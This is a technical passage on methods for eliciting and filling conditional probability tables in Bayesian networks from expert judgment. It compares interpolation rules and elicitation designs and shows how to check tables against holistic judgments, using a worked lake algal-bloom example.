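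P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ wⱼ × P(x | the combination compatible with yⱼ).

In the example of a company whose efficiency depends on morale, training and management, this requires 15 rows instead of 125. If very high morale is paired with very good training and very good managers, and so on down the scale, only five different rows remain. In the worked example, the expert gives a probability of 0.80 to the efficiency level that matches the three parents. The calculation then gives the following result for very high morale combined with very poor training and management.

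| Weights (morale, training, management) | Very low | Low | Average | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The first row has two peaks, which the paper accepts as a description of a confusing situation. But in that row the company has a 3% chance of being average, and an expert who thinks its strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out would expect average to be one of the more likely outcomes.

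Each term in the rule's sum depends on the state of only one parent, so changing that parent's state shifts the child's probabilities by the same amount whatever states the other parents are in. The paper nevertheless presents the rule as an alternative to noisy-OR for parents that do not act independently. If the compatible states do not match one to one, the rule may also mix an assessed row with others, so that the table contains a different distribution from the one the expert gave.

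In *Issues in the Probability Elicitation Process of Expert-Based Bayesian Networks*, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues point out another gap: an expert may find several combinations equally compatible. A later extension averages the expert's probabilities for those combinations.

### Ranked nodes

The ranked nodes method is for variables with ordered states, such as low, medium and high. It treats each variable as a position on a scale from 0 to 1 and divides the scale equally among the states. With three states, "low" covers 0 to 1/3, and its midpoint is 1/6. The analyst chooses one of four functions to calculate the centre of the child's distribution from the parents' positions.

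Suppose success at a task depends on skill, concentration and how easy the task is. Skill is low (position 1/6) and the other two are high (5/6). In the formulas below, zᵢ is the position of parent i, wᵢ is its weight and n is the number of parents. The examples give every parent a weight of 3 in the weighted minimum and maximum, and equal weights in the other two functions.

| Function | Formula | Centre in the example |
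|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Σwᵢzᵢ / Σwᵢ | 0.61 |
| Weighted minimum | smallest value of (wᵢzᵢ + the other positions) / (wᵢ + n − 1) | 0.43 |
| Weighted maximum | largest value of the same expression | 0.70 |
| Mixture of minimum and maximum | (w_min × lowest position + w_max × highest position) / (w_min + w_max) | 0.50 |

The weighted minimum suits tasks where one weakness can spoil the result, and the weighted maximum suits tasks where one strength can improve it a lot. The analyst then places a normal distribution around the centre, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and takes the share that falls in each state as that state's probability. With a centre of 0.43 and a variance of 0.01, the probabilities of low, medium and high success are about 0.16, 0.83 and 0.01. The full method repeats the calculation for several points within each parent's interval, which usually spreads the probability more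 evenly across the row.

With three parents, an expert only has to choose the function and provide three weights and a variance. Few experts know what a weight of 3 means, so analysts have mostly found the values by trial and error. In Laitila and Virtanen's more systematic procedure, the expert names the two most likely states of the child in rows where one parent is at the opposite extreme from all the others, and a program finds the functions and weights that fit those answers.

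The two most likely states are always neighbours on the scale, so the method cannot represent an expert's belief that the outcome will be either very good or very bad. When the parents and the child have the same number of states and all the parents are in the middle state, the child's most likely state must also be the middle one. An analyst can avoid some of these limits by dividing the table into parts and using different parameters for each, but this requires more inputs.

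### Functional interpolation

Functional interpolation also relies on ordered states, but it starts from more rows. The expert assesses every combination in which each parent is in either its best or its worst state, which makes 2ⁿ rows for n parents. The analyst fits a normal distribution to each row, then calculates the means and variances of the rows in between. For example, if the four assessed rows for two parents have means of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, linear interpolation gives a mean of 0.425 for the row in which both parents are halfway between their extremes.

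Because the expert assesses all the extreme combinations, the rule can represent parents that reinforce or cancel each other. *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* (2016) evaluated this rule and four others for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors at work. According to Blomaard and colleagues, functional interpolation dealt best with strong influences and with uncertainty, but required more from the experts. It saves no assessments when every parent has two states, so the ecologist would still have to assess all eight rows of the lake's table.

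### InterBeta

InterBeta needs only the best and worst rows, plus weights if the parents differ in importance. It represents each row by a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β). The software finds the beta distributions that best match the two rows from the expert, and calculates the parameters of every other row from them:

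α = W × α_best + (1 − W) × α_worst

β = W × β_best + (1 − W) × β_worst

The row weight W is 1 for the best row and 0 for the worst. For any other row, the analyst scores each parent from 0 (worst state) to 1 (best state) and takes a weighted average of the scores. To set the parents' weights, Barons and colleagues suggest asking the expert which parent matters most and how important each of the others is in comparison, for example "80% as important".

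Suppose the worst row is Beta(2, 8), the best row is Beta(8, 2), and a third row has a weight of 0.5. Its parameters are 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. The probabilities of the child's three states are the areas under the Beta(5, 5) density over three equal parts of the scale.

| Row | Lowest state | Middle state | Highest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst row, Beta(2, 8) | 0.857 | 0.142 | 0.001 |
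| Best row, Beta(8, 2) | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.857 |
| InterBeta's halfway row, Beta(5, 5) | 0.145 | 0.710 | 0.145 |
| Average of the two end rows | 0.429 | 0.142 | 0.429 |

InterBeta's row has one peak in the middle, as most experts would expect halfway between bad and good conditions. Averaging the probabilities of the end rows instead gives two peaks and makes the middle state the least likely. Barons and colleagues therefore interpolate the parameters of the distributions, not the distributions themselves.

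The expert can add detail by giving a weight to each state of each parent, or to each row. Row weights can represent interactions, such as a parent that reverses the effect of the others. But every row must still lie on the line between the two end rows, so the method cannot represent a combination of parent states that leads to an entirely different distribution.

The rule is less well defined for yes/no children, because an end row contains only one independent probability and a beta distribution has two parameters. Many beta distributions therefore match the expert's answer equally well, and they can lead to different intermediate rows.

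### Choosing a rule

The numbers of inputs in this table are Laitila and Virtanen's, for a child and three parents with five states each.

| Rule | Inputs | Suitable when | Cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR, or noisy-MAX for more states | 48 | each parent can cause the effect by itself | parents that reinforce or block each other |
| Additive log-odds (likelihood method) | 26 | each parent multiplies the odds by a fixed factor | a parent whose factor depends on another parent |
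| Cain's factors | no procedure for five states | each unfavourable parent removes a fixed share of the remaining advantage | a parent that matters only in some combinations |
| Weighted sum | 23 | the parents' states usually go together | interactions, or a single peak between two distant ones |
| Ranked nodes | 4 | states are ordered, and the average, weakest or strongest parent decides | two separate peaks |
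| Functional interpolation | 32 | states are ordered and the parents interact at their extremes | middle states that depart from the trend |
| InterBeta with parent weights | 11 | states are ordered and each parent shifts the child along one scale | interactions, or rows off the line between the end rows |

The counts are only a rough guide to the work involved, because a weight or a variance can be harder to judge than a probability.

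### Tests on food security and bees

Barons and colleagues tested InterBeta on two tables that experts had already completed using the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately, discuss their answers and estimate again. One was the honey bee table. For the other, five experts judged how many of 100 households in Victoria, Australia, would have high, marginal, low or very low food security, given physical access to food, food availability and household income. This table had 12 rows and 48 entries.

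The researchers gave InterBeta part of each table and compared the rows it produced with the experts' own. They measured the difference mainly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The results for the equally weighted average of the five food security experts were as follows.

| Information given to InterBeta | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Best and worst rows only | 0.18 |
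| With parent weights | 0.05 |
| With a weight for each parent state | 0.03 |
| With a weight for each row | 0.02 |
| With separate beta parameters for each row | 0.01 |

Most of the improvement came from the parent weights. Without them, the rule treats all parents as equally important, but the experts considered income by far the strongest influence. For households with high income but poor access and poor availability, the experts' average estimate of the share with high food security was 0.75, while the unweighted rule gave 0.23.

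Some of these errors cancelled out over the whole table. If all 12 combinations are equally common, the experts' table implies that about 50% of households have high food security, while the table filled in from the end rows alone implies 38%. An overall figure can therefore look acceptable even when individual rows are badly wrong.

The bee table shows the same problem. One expert gave probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.60 for the three rows with one unfavourable condition, but InterBeta without weights gave 0.43 for all three. With parent weights, the divergence for the experts' combined table was 0.006 when the row weights were calculated with an arithmetic mean and 0.003 with a geometric mean. Cain's method had a divergence of 0.002, but it calculated only three of the eight rows and took the other five directly from the experts.

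The weights in these studies came from a computer search for the values that best reproduced the experts' complete tables, not from the experts. Barons and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to pretending that experts could supply weights that perfectly matched their thinking. The version without weights was the only one to use just what an expert would have provided in practice, and it was the least accurate.

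### Tests on the polar bear tables

Blomaard and colleagues compared InterBeta with ranked nodes and functional interpolation on the same two tables and on 16 more from a network about the survival of polar bears. Eight experts had agreed on the polar bear tables by circulating a spreadsheet. The largest, called "Ice", had three parents, 72 rows and 288 entries. The last column below gives the share of rows in which the rule's most likely state matched the experts'.

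| Rule | Inputs | Average divergence | Same most likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, end rows only | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta, parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta, parent state weights | 18 | 0.12 | 74% |
| InterBeta, row weights | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Functional interpolation, beta distribution | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Ranked nodes, parameters calculated from assessed rows | 32 | 0.28 | 54% |

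InterBeta with parent weights did better than the two other methods with fewer inputs, and Blomaard and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise. Still, its most likely state differed from the experts' in 17 of the 72 rows. Adding an assessed row from the middle of the table did not reliably help. With parent weights, it raised agreement with the experts to 81% but also increased the divergence from 0.13 to 0.65, which suggests that some rows became much worse.

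As in the earlier study, a program tuned each rule's parameters to minimize the divergence from the complete table. The results therefore show the best each rule can do, not what it would achieve with experts' own parameters, and the gap could be larger for some rules than for others. An expert can probably judge the relative importance of two parents more easily than the variance of a truncated normal distribution. But no one has yet compared the rules under controlled conditions using parameters from real experts, and Blomaard and colleagues call for such a study.

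The comparison also treats the complete tables as correct. An expert who fills in 72 rows gets tired, so some of the disagreement may come from the expert's mistakes. Blomaard and colleagues point out that a table generated by a rule could be closer to the truth than the expert's complete table.

Because few complete tables from experts are available, the researchers also simulated tables with three parents. In some, all the parents were equally strongly correlated with the child. In others, the correlation increased from parent to parent, or one parent had a correlation of 0.9 and the others 0.1. They used these tables only to compare versions of InterBeta with each other, not with the other rules. Using an arithmetic mean to calculate row weights generally worked as well as or better than using a "shifted" geometric mean. The ordinary geometric mean was unsuitable because it gives a weight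 of 0 to every row in which any parent is in its worst state.

They also tested a variant called ExtraBeta, in which the expert chooses one good row and one bad row to assess instead of the two extremes. It often did about as well as InterBeta, provided the two rows were very different.

### What experts do with a filled table

Most descriptions of these rules recommend that the expert review the filled table and correct it. Hassall, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating the elicitation of beliefs for use in Bayesian Belief modelling*, found that this may not happen. Their software, ACE, asks for the weight of each parent and the direction of its effect, and calculates a score for each row:

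score = Σ(weight × position of the parent's state) / Σ weights,

where the position runs from 0 to 1. For a two-state child, the score is the probability of the higher state. The expert would have to correct the result in many cases, because the rule always gives a probability of 0 to one extreme row and 1 to the other. For the lake, it would make a bloom impossible when no condition holds and certain when all three do. If the child has three states, the middle one gets a probability of 1/3 in every row. Hassall and colleagues intended these numbers only as a starting point.

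Eight volunteers used the software to fill in tables for a network about road safety. They had 25 minutes with the scoring rule and 25 without it, and half started with the rule. They completed more tables with the rule, and all eight preferred it, but they tended to keep its default values. The researchers saw the same in four workshops on soil health, where 27 experts started from pre-filled tables and made few changes. Some were short of time and daunted by the number of tables, while others were not confident enough in their own views to change the software's values.

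When filling in a table by hand, one volunteer judged that a cycle lane makes a road less likely to be safe if the road has many crashes and more than one death, but more likely to be safe in all other cases. The pre-filled table showed the cycle lane improving safety in every case, and the volunteer did not correct it. However, some volunteers lost track of the relative importance of the parents when filling in so many rows by hand. The study was also small, and volunteers who had already filled in the tables once may have taken less care the second time.

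An unedited table is therefore weak evidence that the expert agrees with it. Hassall and colleagues recommend that, when time is short, experts be asked to identify the combinations that depart from the overall trend and edit those rows individually.

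## Choosing the rows to ask about

An analyst who uses a filling rule has to choose which rows the expert will assess. In *Designing elicitation of expert knowledge into conditional probability tables in Bayesian networks* (2017), Alkhairy and Low-Choy treat this as a problem in the design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing a few informative tests from many possible ones. The parents correspond to the factors that an experimenter varies, each row is a possible test, and the expert's answer takes the place of a measurement. The chosen rows should let the analyst estimate the rule's parameters and also detect wrong answers, which usually takes more rows than estimation alone.

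### The main designs

The smallest design consists of the best and worst rows. *Probabilistic ecological risk assessment for deep‐sea mining* describes a network that used these two rows and filled in the rest with weights, to reduce the burden on the experts. These rows also seem easy to assess. In *A Bayesian Modelling Framework for Integration of Ecosystem Services into Freshwater Resources*, twelve outside experts started each table with the best case and then the worst, and generally found both easy. However, their instructions suggested a probability above 90% for the most likely outcome, which may have influenced the numbers.

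If the expert has never seen either extreme, two less extreme rows can replace them, as in ExtraBeta. If one parent matters much more than the others, Blomaard and colleagues suggest choosing a good row with that parent in its best state and a bad row with that parent in its worst state.

Cain's interpolation uses a one-at-a-time design, which consists of the best row, the worst row, and every row that differs from the best in only one parent. Each question differs little from the last, so the expert can easily picture the change, but most of the rows are close to the best one. A variant adds the rows that differ from the worst in only one parent. If the analyst already knows that one parent alters the effects of the others, the expert can go through the design once for each state of that parent.

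Froese, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling seasonal habitat suitability for wide-ranging species*, used a one-at-a-time design at a workshop where 18 experts assessed habitat for wild pigs in northern Australia. Six of the experts later revised their tables in interviews with less time pressure, using two methods that Froese and colleagues call "more flexible and robust to error". For one method, the experts gave a best estimate and a 95% interval for the same kind of key rows. The other was the ranked nodes method, which uses weights instead of rows.

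Functional interpolation requires all the "corner" rows, in which every parent is in either its best or its worst state. An orthogonal array is a smaller, balanced selection from the whole table. The expert can also assess every row, but Hassall and colleagues point out that even their simple road safety network, with six tables, has almost 70 rows and needs more than 150 estimates.

The table below gives the number of rows for four sets of parents.

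| Design | Three two-state parents (the lake) | Seven two-state parents | Four three-state parents | Three five-state parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One parent changed at a time from the best row, plus the worst row | 5 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| One parent switched to its opposite extreme, from both ends | 8 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| All corners | 8 | 128 | 16 | 8 |
| Orthogonal array | 4 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
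| Full table | 8 | 128 | 81 | 125 |
| *Parameters of an additive log-odds rule* | *4* | *8* | *9* | *13* |

The last line gives the fewest rows from which an analyst could estimate a separate effect for every parent state when the child is yes/no. Three of the designs (best and worst only, one parent switched to its opposite extreme, and all corners) leave out the parents' middle states, so an analyst cannot use them to estimate the effects of those states, even where they have enough rows.

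### How an orthogonal array works

Engineers often take their arrays from a catalogue by Taguchi. In *Taguchi's Orthogonal Arrays Are Classical Designs of Experiments* (1991), Kacker, Lagergren and Filliben trace these arrays to earlier mathematical work by R. C. Bose and others. In an orthogonal array, each combination of states of any two parents appears in the same number of rows. For the lake, four rows are enough:

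- none
- N and S
- W and S
- W and N

For example, one row has both warm water and high nutrients, one has neither, one has warm water without high nutrients, and one has high nutrients without warm water. Swapping "present" and "absent" for all three conditions gives another array, with the rows W alone, N alone, S alone, and all three together. Kacker and colleagues call such arrays equivalent, so the analyst can choose whichever the expert finds easier to picture.

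The advantage of an array is that every answer helps to estimate every effect. If the expert assesses the rows none, W, N and S, the effect of warm water is the log-odds for W minus the log-odds for none, and the other two answers contribute nothing. With the rows W, N, S and WNS (all three conditions), the effect of warm water is

½ × (W + WNS − N − S),

where each letter stands for the log-odds in that row. The effects of nutrients and still water cancel out. If every answer has a random error of the same size, the variance of this estimate is half that of the simple difference, although both designs have four rows.

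This calculation assumes that the conditions do not interact. In the array that starts with "none", still water occurs in exactly the rows with either warmth or high nutrients, but not both. A joint effect of warmth and nutrients would therefore look like an effect of still water. Arrays are also harder for the expert, because several parents change from one row to the next. Taguchi's layout helps a little, since the left-hand columns change least often. Kacker and colleagues recommend these columns for factors that are expensive or difficult to vary, and an analyst could use them for the parent whose changes the expert finds hardest to imagine.

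### A test with one expert

Alkhairy and Low-Choy compared designs on a table about species distribution models, which predict where a species lives from data on its environment. They wanted to know how the quality of a model's predictions depends on four settings: the choice of environmental variables, the source of data on places where the species is absent, the complexity of the regression, and its link function. Each setting had three options, so the full table had 81 rows.

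One expert assessed the nine rows of a Taguchi array and the ten rows of a one-at-a-time design. Two rows belong to both, so the composite of the two designs has 17 rows. For each row, the expert gave a range, a level of confidence and a best estimate, in the outside-in order. Alkhairy and Low-Choy then fitted an additive log-odds rule to each design and to the composite. The rule had nine coefficients, one for the starting level and two for each setting.

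All three fits ranked the settings similarly. The composite's 95% intervals for the coefficients were 25% to 52% narrower than the array's and 37% to 72% narrower than the one-at-a-time design's. Some of the narrowing comes from having more answers. If all rows were equally informative, going from 9 to 17 answers would narrow the intervals by about 27%.

The rule fitted to the array matched about 14 of the expert's 17 values, and the one fitted to the one-at-a-time design matched about 13. Alkhairy and Low-Choy conclude that the array was more efficient and gave more accurate results. But a difference of one value is very small, and the 17 values include those used to fit each rule. If each rule matched all the values it was fitted to, the array's rule correctly predicted about five of the other eight, and the one-at-a-time rule about three of the other seven.

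The widths of the intervals are also a poor guide to accuracy. In this kind of regression they depend on which rows the expert assessed, the values given and how confident the expert was, so an expert who is confidently wrong also produces narrow intervals. The case study had only one expert and one table, and no independent measure of the true probabilities. It supports using an array where parents interact little, but it cannot show that arrays are generally better.

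Alkhairy and Low-Choy suggest that the composite is useful in practice because its one-at-a-time questions can serve as a warm-up for the harder ones in the array. The composite also has eight more rows than the rule has coefficients, while the one-at-a-time design has one extra row and the array has no extra rows.

### When every residual is zero

*Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023) describes elicitation for a family of regression models that includes the additive log-odds rule. The expert must assess at least as many scenarios as the model has coefficients. In the most basic version of one established method, the two numbers are equal. Kacker and colleagues call an array "saturated" when estimating the effects of its factors uses up all its rows in this way. The four-row array for the lake and the nine-row array for four three-state parents are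 both saturated.

If an expert assesses only as many rows as the rule has parameters, the fit cannot reveal an error. Suppose the ecologist assesses only the rows none, W, N and S. The additive log-odds rule has four parameters, so it reproduces the four answers exactly, whatever they are. If the ecologist says 0.90 for high nutrients alone instead of 0.10, perhaps by giving the probability of no bloom, the residuals (the differences between the ecologist's answers and the rule's values) are still all zero. The rest of the table changes as follows.

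| Conditions that hold | Rule with 0.10 for N | Rule with 0.90 for N |
|---|---|---|
| W and N | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| W and S | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| N and S | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| W, N and S | 0.55 | 0.99 |

One slip has made a bloom almost certain in three rows that the ecologist never assessed. The slip does not violate the agreed ordering, which only requires the probabilities for W, N and S to be no lower than the one for none. With the saturated array W, N, S and WNS, the slip would violate the ordering, because 0.90 for nutrients alone is higher than 0.50 for all three conditions. A mistaken answer of 0.40 for nutrients alone would not violate it, and the residuals would again be zero.

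### Spare rows

A spare row is one that the expert assesses beyond the minimum needed to fit the rule. If the ecologist also assesses the row with all three conditions and says 0.50, the analyst can compare this with the 0.99 predicted from the other four answers, a difference of 4.59 in log-odds. If the ecologist had correctly said 0.10 for high nutrients, the rule would have predicted 0.55, a difference of only 0.20 in log-odds.

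The choice of spare row matters. The row with warm and still water would have been useless here, because its prediction does not depend on the answer for high nutrients. The prediction for all three conditions depends on all four answers:

log-odds(WNS) = W + N + S − 2 × none.

With one spare row, the analyst can tell that something is wrong, but not which answer is wrong. If the analyst fits the rule to all five rows by least squares on the log-odds scale, the residuals are −1.15 for none, 0.57 for each of W, N and S, and −0.57 for WNS. The largest in absolute size is for none, although that answer is correct. In this design, the row with no conditions always has the largest residual, whichever answer is wrong.

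A second spare row is still not enough to trace every error. If the analyst adds W and N, an error in the answer for W looks just like an error in the answer for N. The other rows cover only summers with both warmth and high nutrients or with neither, so they cannot separate the two effects. With three spare rows, or seven of the lake's eight rows, the analyst can trace any single error, provided the rule is otherwise correct.

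That condition matters because parents that interact, as nutrients and still water may, also produce large residuals. But if there are spare rows, the analyst can at least try a rule that includes an interaction. Hosack's method allows this because the statistician can fit alternative models to the same answers after the session.

### Held-back rows

A held-back row is one that the expert assesses but the analyst leaves out of the fit and uses to test the rule's prediction. The analyst chooses it before seeing the expert's answer, rather than setting it aside afterwards because the answer looks wrong.

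Holding a row back makes a conflict easier to see, because an answer included in the fit pulls the rule towards itself. In the example with 0.90 for high nutrients, the residual for the row with all three conditions is −0.57 when the analyst includes that row in the fit, but the difference is −4.59 when the row is held back.

The best rows to hold back differ from the fitted rows in several parents, because the rule extrapolates furthest there. The expert should still be able to picture these situations, since otherwise a poor match may come from the expert guessing. After the comparison, the analyst can add the held-back answers and fit the rule again, which gives better estimates but leaves no unused answers for another test.

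### Repeated questions

Repeating a question tests the expert's consistency but does not test the rule. If the ecologist says 0.90 for high nutrients early in the session and 0.10 for the same question near the end, the analyst can spot the slip without any spare rows. It helps to ask for the probability of no bloom the second time, so that the ecologist cannot simply repeat a remembered number. Repetition would not reveal a lasting misunderstanding, such as a wrong definition of "high nutrients", because the ecologist would make the same mistake both times.

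Repeating questions also helps show how much disagreement with the rule to expect from ordinary imprecision. Suppose the ecologist says 0.10 the first time and 0.14 the second, a difference of 0.38 in log-odds. The prediction for all three conditions combines the errors in four answers. If errors are independent and of similar size, the prediction will typically differ from the ecologist's answer by twice as much as two answers to the same question differ, or about 0.76 here. Imprecision could then easily explain a difference of 0.20, but not one of 4.59. A single repeated question gives a very rough estimate, so it is better to repeat two or three from different parts of the table.

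### Budgeting for checks

The analyst should count the rule's parameters before the session and reserve some questions for checks. For the lake, fitting the rule takes four rows. Three spare rows for checking and one repeated question bring the total to eight questions, which is also the number of rows in the full table. The ecologist might as well assess every row, which leaves four for checking the rule.

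With four three-state parents, the 17 rows of the composite design are a reasonable starting point. The analyst could fit the rule to the nine rows of the array, hold back the other eight, and ask about the two shared rows twice, once in each part of the session. For a yes/no child, this requires 19 answers if the expert gives only a best estimate for each row. If the expert also gives a range and a level of confidence, it requires 76 answers, which probably means two sessions.

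When there is no time for this, a simpler rule can free some rows for checks. If the analyst assumes that each parent's middle state lies halfway between its extremes on the log-odds scale, the rule has five parameters instead of nine, and the nine-row array has four rows to spare. The assumption may be wrong for some parents, but the spare rows can help the analyst detect this. The check questions are best mixed with the others, because if they all come last, the expert's tiredness may look like a failure of the rule.

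## Asking for holistic judgments and comparing them with the network

A holistic judgment tests many entries of a table at once, whereas spare rows and repeated questions test individual entries. It also tests the probabilities of the parents, which an analyst cannot check by asking about rows.

### The lake's overall probability of a bloom

The simplest holistic quantity is a variable's overall, or marginal, probability, which for the lake is the chance of a bloom in an unspecified summer. If all eight combinations of conditions were equally common, it would be 0.25. Suppose instead that the water is warm in 40% of summers, nutrients are high in 30%, and the water is still in 50%, and that the three conditions are independent. High nutrients and still water without warmth then occur together in 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9% of summers. The bloom probability in that row is 0.80, so the row contributes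 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.072 to the marginal probability.

| Conditions that hold | Share of summers | Probability of a bloom | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.0042 |
| W | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.0112 |
| N | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0090 |
| S | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.0105 |
| W and N | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.0180 |
| W and S | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.0210 |
| N and S | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.0720 |
| W, N and S | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.0300 |
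| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.1759** |

The table therefore implies a probability of 0.176. Asked directly, the ecologist says 0.12, or about one summer in eight.

The row for high nutrients and still water covers 9% of summers but contributes 41% of the total. It is also the only row that contributes more than the gap of 0.056, so its entry is the only one that could close the gap by itself. That entry would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.18.

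Other explanations fit just as well. Several rows could each be a little too high. If nutrients were high in 15% of summers instead of 30%, the network would also give 0.12 without any change to the table. The conditions may not be independent, or the ecologist may have forgotten some blooms. One overall figure cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it helps to ask for other holistic judgments.

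### Other quantities to ask about

The analyst can describe a case but leave out some of the parents, as in this question: "One summer, this lake has high nutrients and still water. You do not know the temperature. How likely is a bloom?" The network takes a weighted average of the two rows that fit the description, which gives 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68.

A diagnostic question goes from the effect back to a cause: "The lake had a bloom last summer. How likely is it that the water was warm?" The network answers this with Bayes' theorem. For the lake, it adds up the contributions of the four warm-water rows and divides by the total:

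P(W | bloom) = (0.0112 + 0.0180 + 0.0210 + 0.0300)/0.1759 = 0.46.

The table therefore implies that more than half of the blooms happen in summers when the water is not warm. An ecologist who mostly remembers blooms from hot summers would disagree, even if each row had seemed reasonable.

Experts who dislike numbers can rank cases instead. Suppose the ecologist knows only that one summer had high nutrients, another had still water and a third had warm water. The network gives these summers bloom probabilities of 0.43, 0.27 and 0.20. If the entry for high nutrients and still water fell to 0.18, warm water would rank above still water, at 0.20 against 0.16. If nutrients were high in only 15% of summers, still water would stay ahead, at 0.18 against 0.16. So if the ecologist is sure that warmth is a better sign of a bloom than stillness, the analyst has reason to check that entry rather than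 the nutrient frequency.

The analyst can also split a broad question into two cases instead of eight. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) uses the example of a major energy crisis in the United States. A person can judge its probability directly, or judge it with and without an oil embargo and combine the two answers. Splitting on a different event, such as a breakthrough in solar energy, gives another estimate of the same probability. For the lake, the analyst could ask separately about summers with and without high nutrients. The network's probabilities are 0.43 with high nutrients and 0.067 without. If the ecologist accepts 0.067 but finds 0.43 far too high, the analyst can concentrate on the four rows with high nutrients.

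Questions about several things happening together make poor checks on the network. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer at or below the probability of the least likely event, and the group greatly overestimated the combined probability. An ecologist could make the same mistake when asked how often the lake has warm, still, nutrient-rich water and a bloom in the same summer. An answer higher than the network's 0.03 would therefore be weak evidence against the table.

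### When to ask

A holistic judgment is a useful check only if the expert does not work it out from the table. Lindley and colleagues compare the analyst to a surveyor, who uses geometry to correct measured angles and distances that never quite fit together. The surveyor can repeat a measurement independently, but an expert usually remembers the earlier answer.

It is therefore best to ask the holistic questions before the expert sees or fills in the table, and to write down the answers before running the network. The ecologist may later choose rows to match the 0.12, but this risk is small because few people can calculate a weighted average of eight rows in their head. Asking afterwards is riskier, because an ecologist who has just given eight probabilities may average the ones that come to mind. If the holistic questions have to come after the table, it is best to ask them on another day.

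Asking for a frequency also helps. The question "In how many of the last 25 summers did this lake have a bloom?" makes the ecologist think about actual summers, and an answer of three gives the same 0.12. The question must use the same definition of a bloom as the table and cover a period when conditions were similar. If farms around the lake have recently started using more fertiliser, the frequency over the last 25 summers may be lower than the probability the network should give for next summer.

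In *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, Burns and Pearl (1980) had half of their participants judge effects from causes for each relationship and the other half judge causes from effects, so no one could copy an answer from one direction to the other. An analyst with several experts could also split the questions between them, but a difference might then come from a disagreement between the experts instead of an error in the table.

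Showing an expert the network's answer and asking whether it looks right is a weaker test than asking for the expert's own judgment and comparing the two. People tend to leave a number from the software unchanged, as Hassall and colleagues found with pre-filled tables.

### Forcing the numbers to agree

When a table and a holistic judgment disagree, changing one entry until they match can go badly wrong. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* gives an example in which an expert gives an event C an overall probability of 0.25. C has one parent, A, with three states.

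| State of A | Probability of the state | Probability of C in that state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.0165 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.1650 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |

The paper gives the total as 0.183, although the contributions add up to 0.1845. Either way, it is well below 0.25. Suppose the expert keeps the first two entries and calculates what the third would have to be:

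(0.25 − 0.0165 − 0.1650)/0.01 = 6.85.

State 2 occurs only 1% of the time, so even raising its entry from 0 to 1, the highest possible probability, would add just 0.01 to the total.

The paper recommends changing an entry that has a large weight and differs clearly from the overall probability. It then changes the entry for state 1 from 0.25 to 0.349. This closes the gap, but it makes C more likely in state 1 than in state 2, which reverses the expert's order. It also violates the paper's own condition, since the old entry equalled the overall probability. The entry for state 0 fits the condition better. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 would also close the gap, but A would then have almost no effect on C.

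Another option in the paper is to multiply all the entries by the same factor. A factor of about 1.36 gives 0.07, 0.34 and 0.41, preserving their order and ratios. These repairs all produce exactly 0.25, so a match between the corrected table and the holistic judgment is no evidence that the analyst corrected the right entry.

Sometimes the holistic judgment is clearly the problem. An overall probability is a weighted average of the rows, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. In the paper's second example, the expert gives C an overall probability of 0.05 and rows of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 for the three states of A. This is possible only if A is always in the last state, but the expert says A is in that state 1% of the time. The paper therefore replaces the overall probability. C has a second parent, whose two rows imply an overall probability of 0.037. The rows for A imply about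 0.024 (the paper has 0.029), which is lower than both rows for the second parent, so the paper adopts 0.037.

In general, though, the paper treats data as most reliable, then the experts' overall probabilities, and then their conditional probabilities, because these are harder to judge. It applies this order to a network of 22 variables for a component of the coolant pumps in French nuclear plants. The standard approach would have required 381 probabilities. The analysts reduced this to 69 by asking only for the overall probability of every variable and for conditional probabilities given one parent at a time. One variable needed 7 conditional probabilities instead of 192.

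This saving depends on assuming that the parents are independent given the child. If two parents are also independent overall, then

P(C | A, B) = P(C | A) × P(C | B)/P(C).

The table is now calculated using the overall probability, so that probability can no longer serve as an outside check. For high nutrients and still water, the lake's table implies 0.43 × 0.27/0.176, or about 0.65, which is close to the 0.68 calculated above. With the ecologist's 0.12 as the overall probability, the formula gives 0.96. The analysts had another check, because the child's overall probability can be calculated separately through each parent. According to the paper, these calculations never give exactly the same number in practice. The analysts took the discrepancies back to the experts, who helped decide which probabilities to keep.

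### Which judgment deserves more trust

The main argument for trusting the network is that random errors in the rows partly cancel out. If each of the lake's eight entries had an independent error of about 0.05, the computed overall probability would typically be wrong by only about 0.02. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* found that calculated probabilities were more accurate than direct ones. It attributes this partly to this cancellation and partly to the calculation producing fewer extreme probabilities. The study's task closely resembled computing a marginal probability from the rows of a table.

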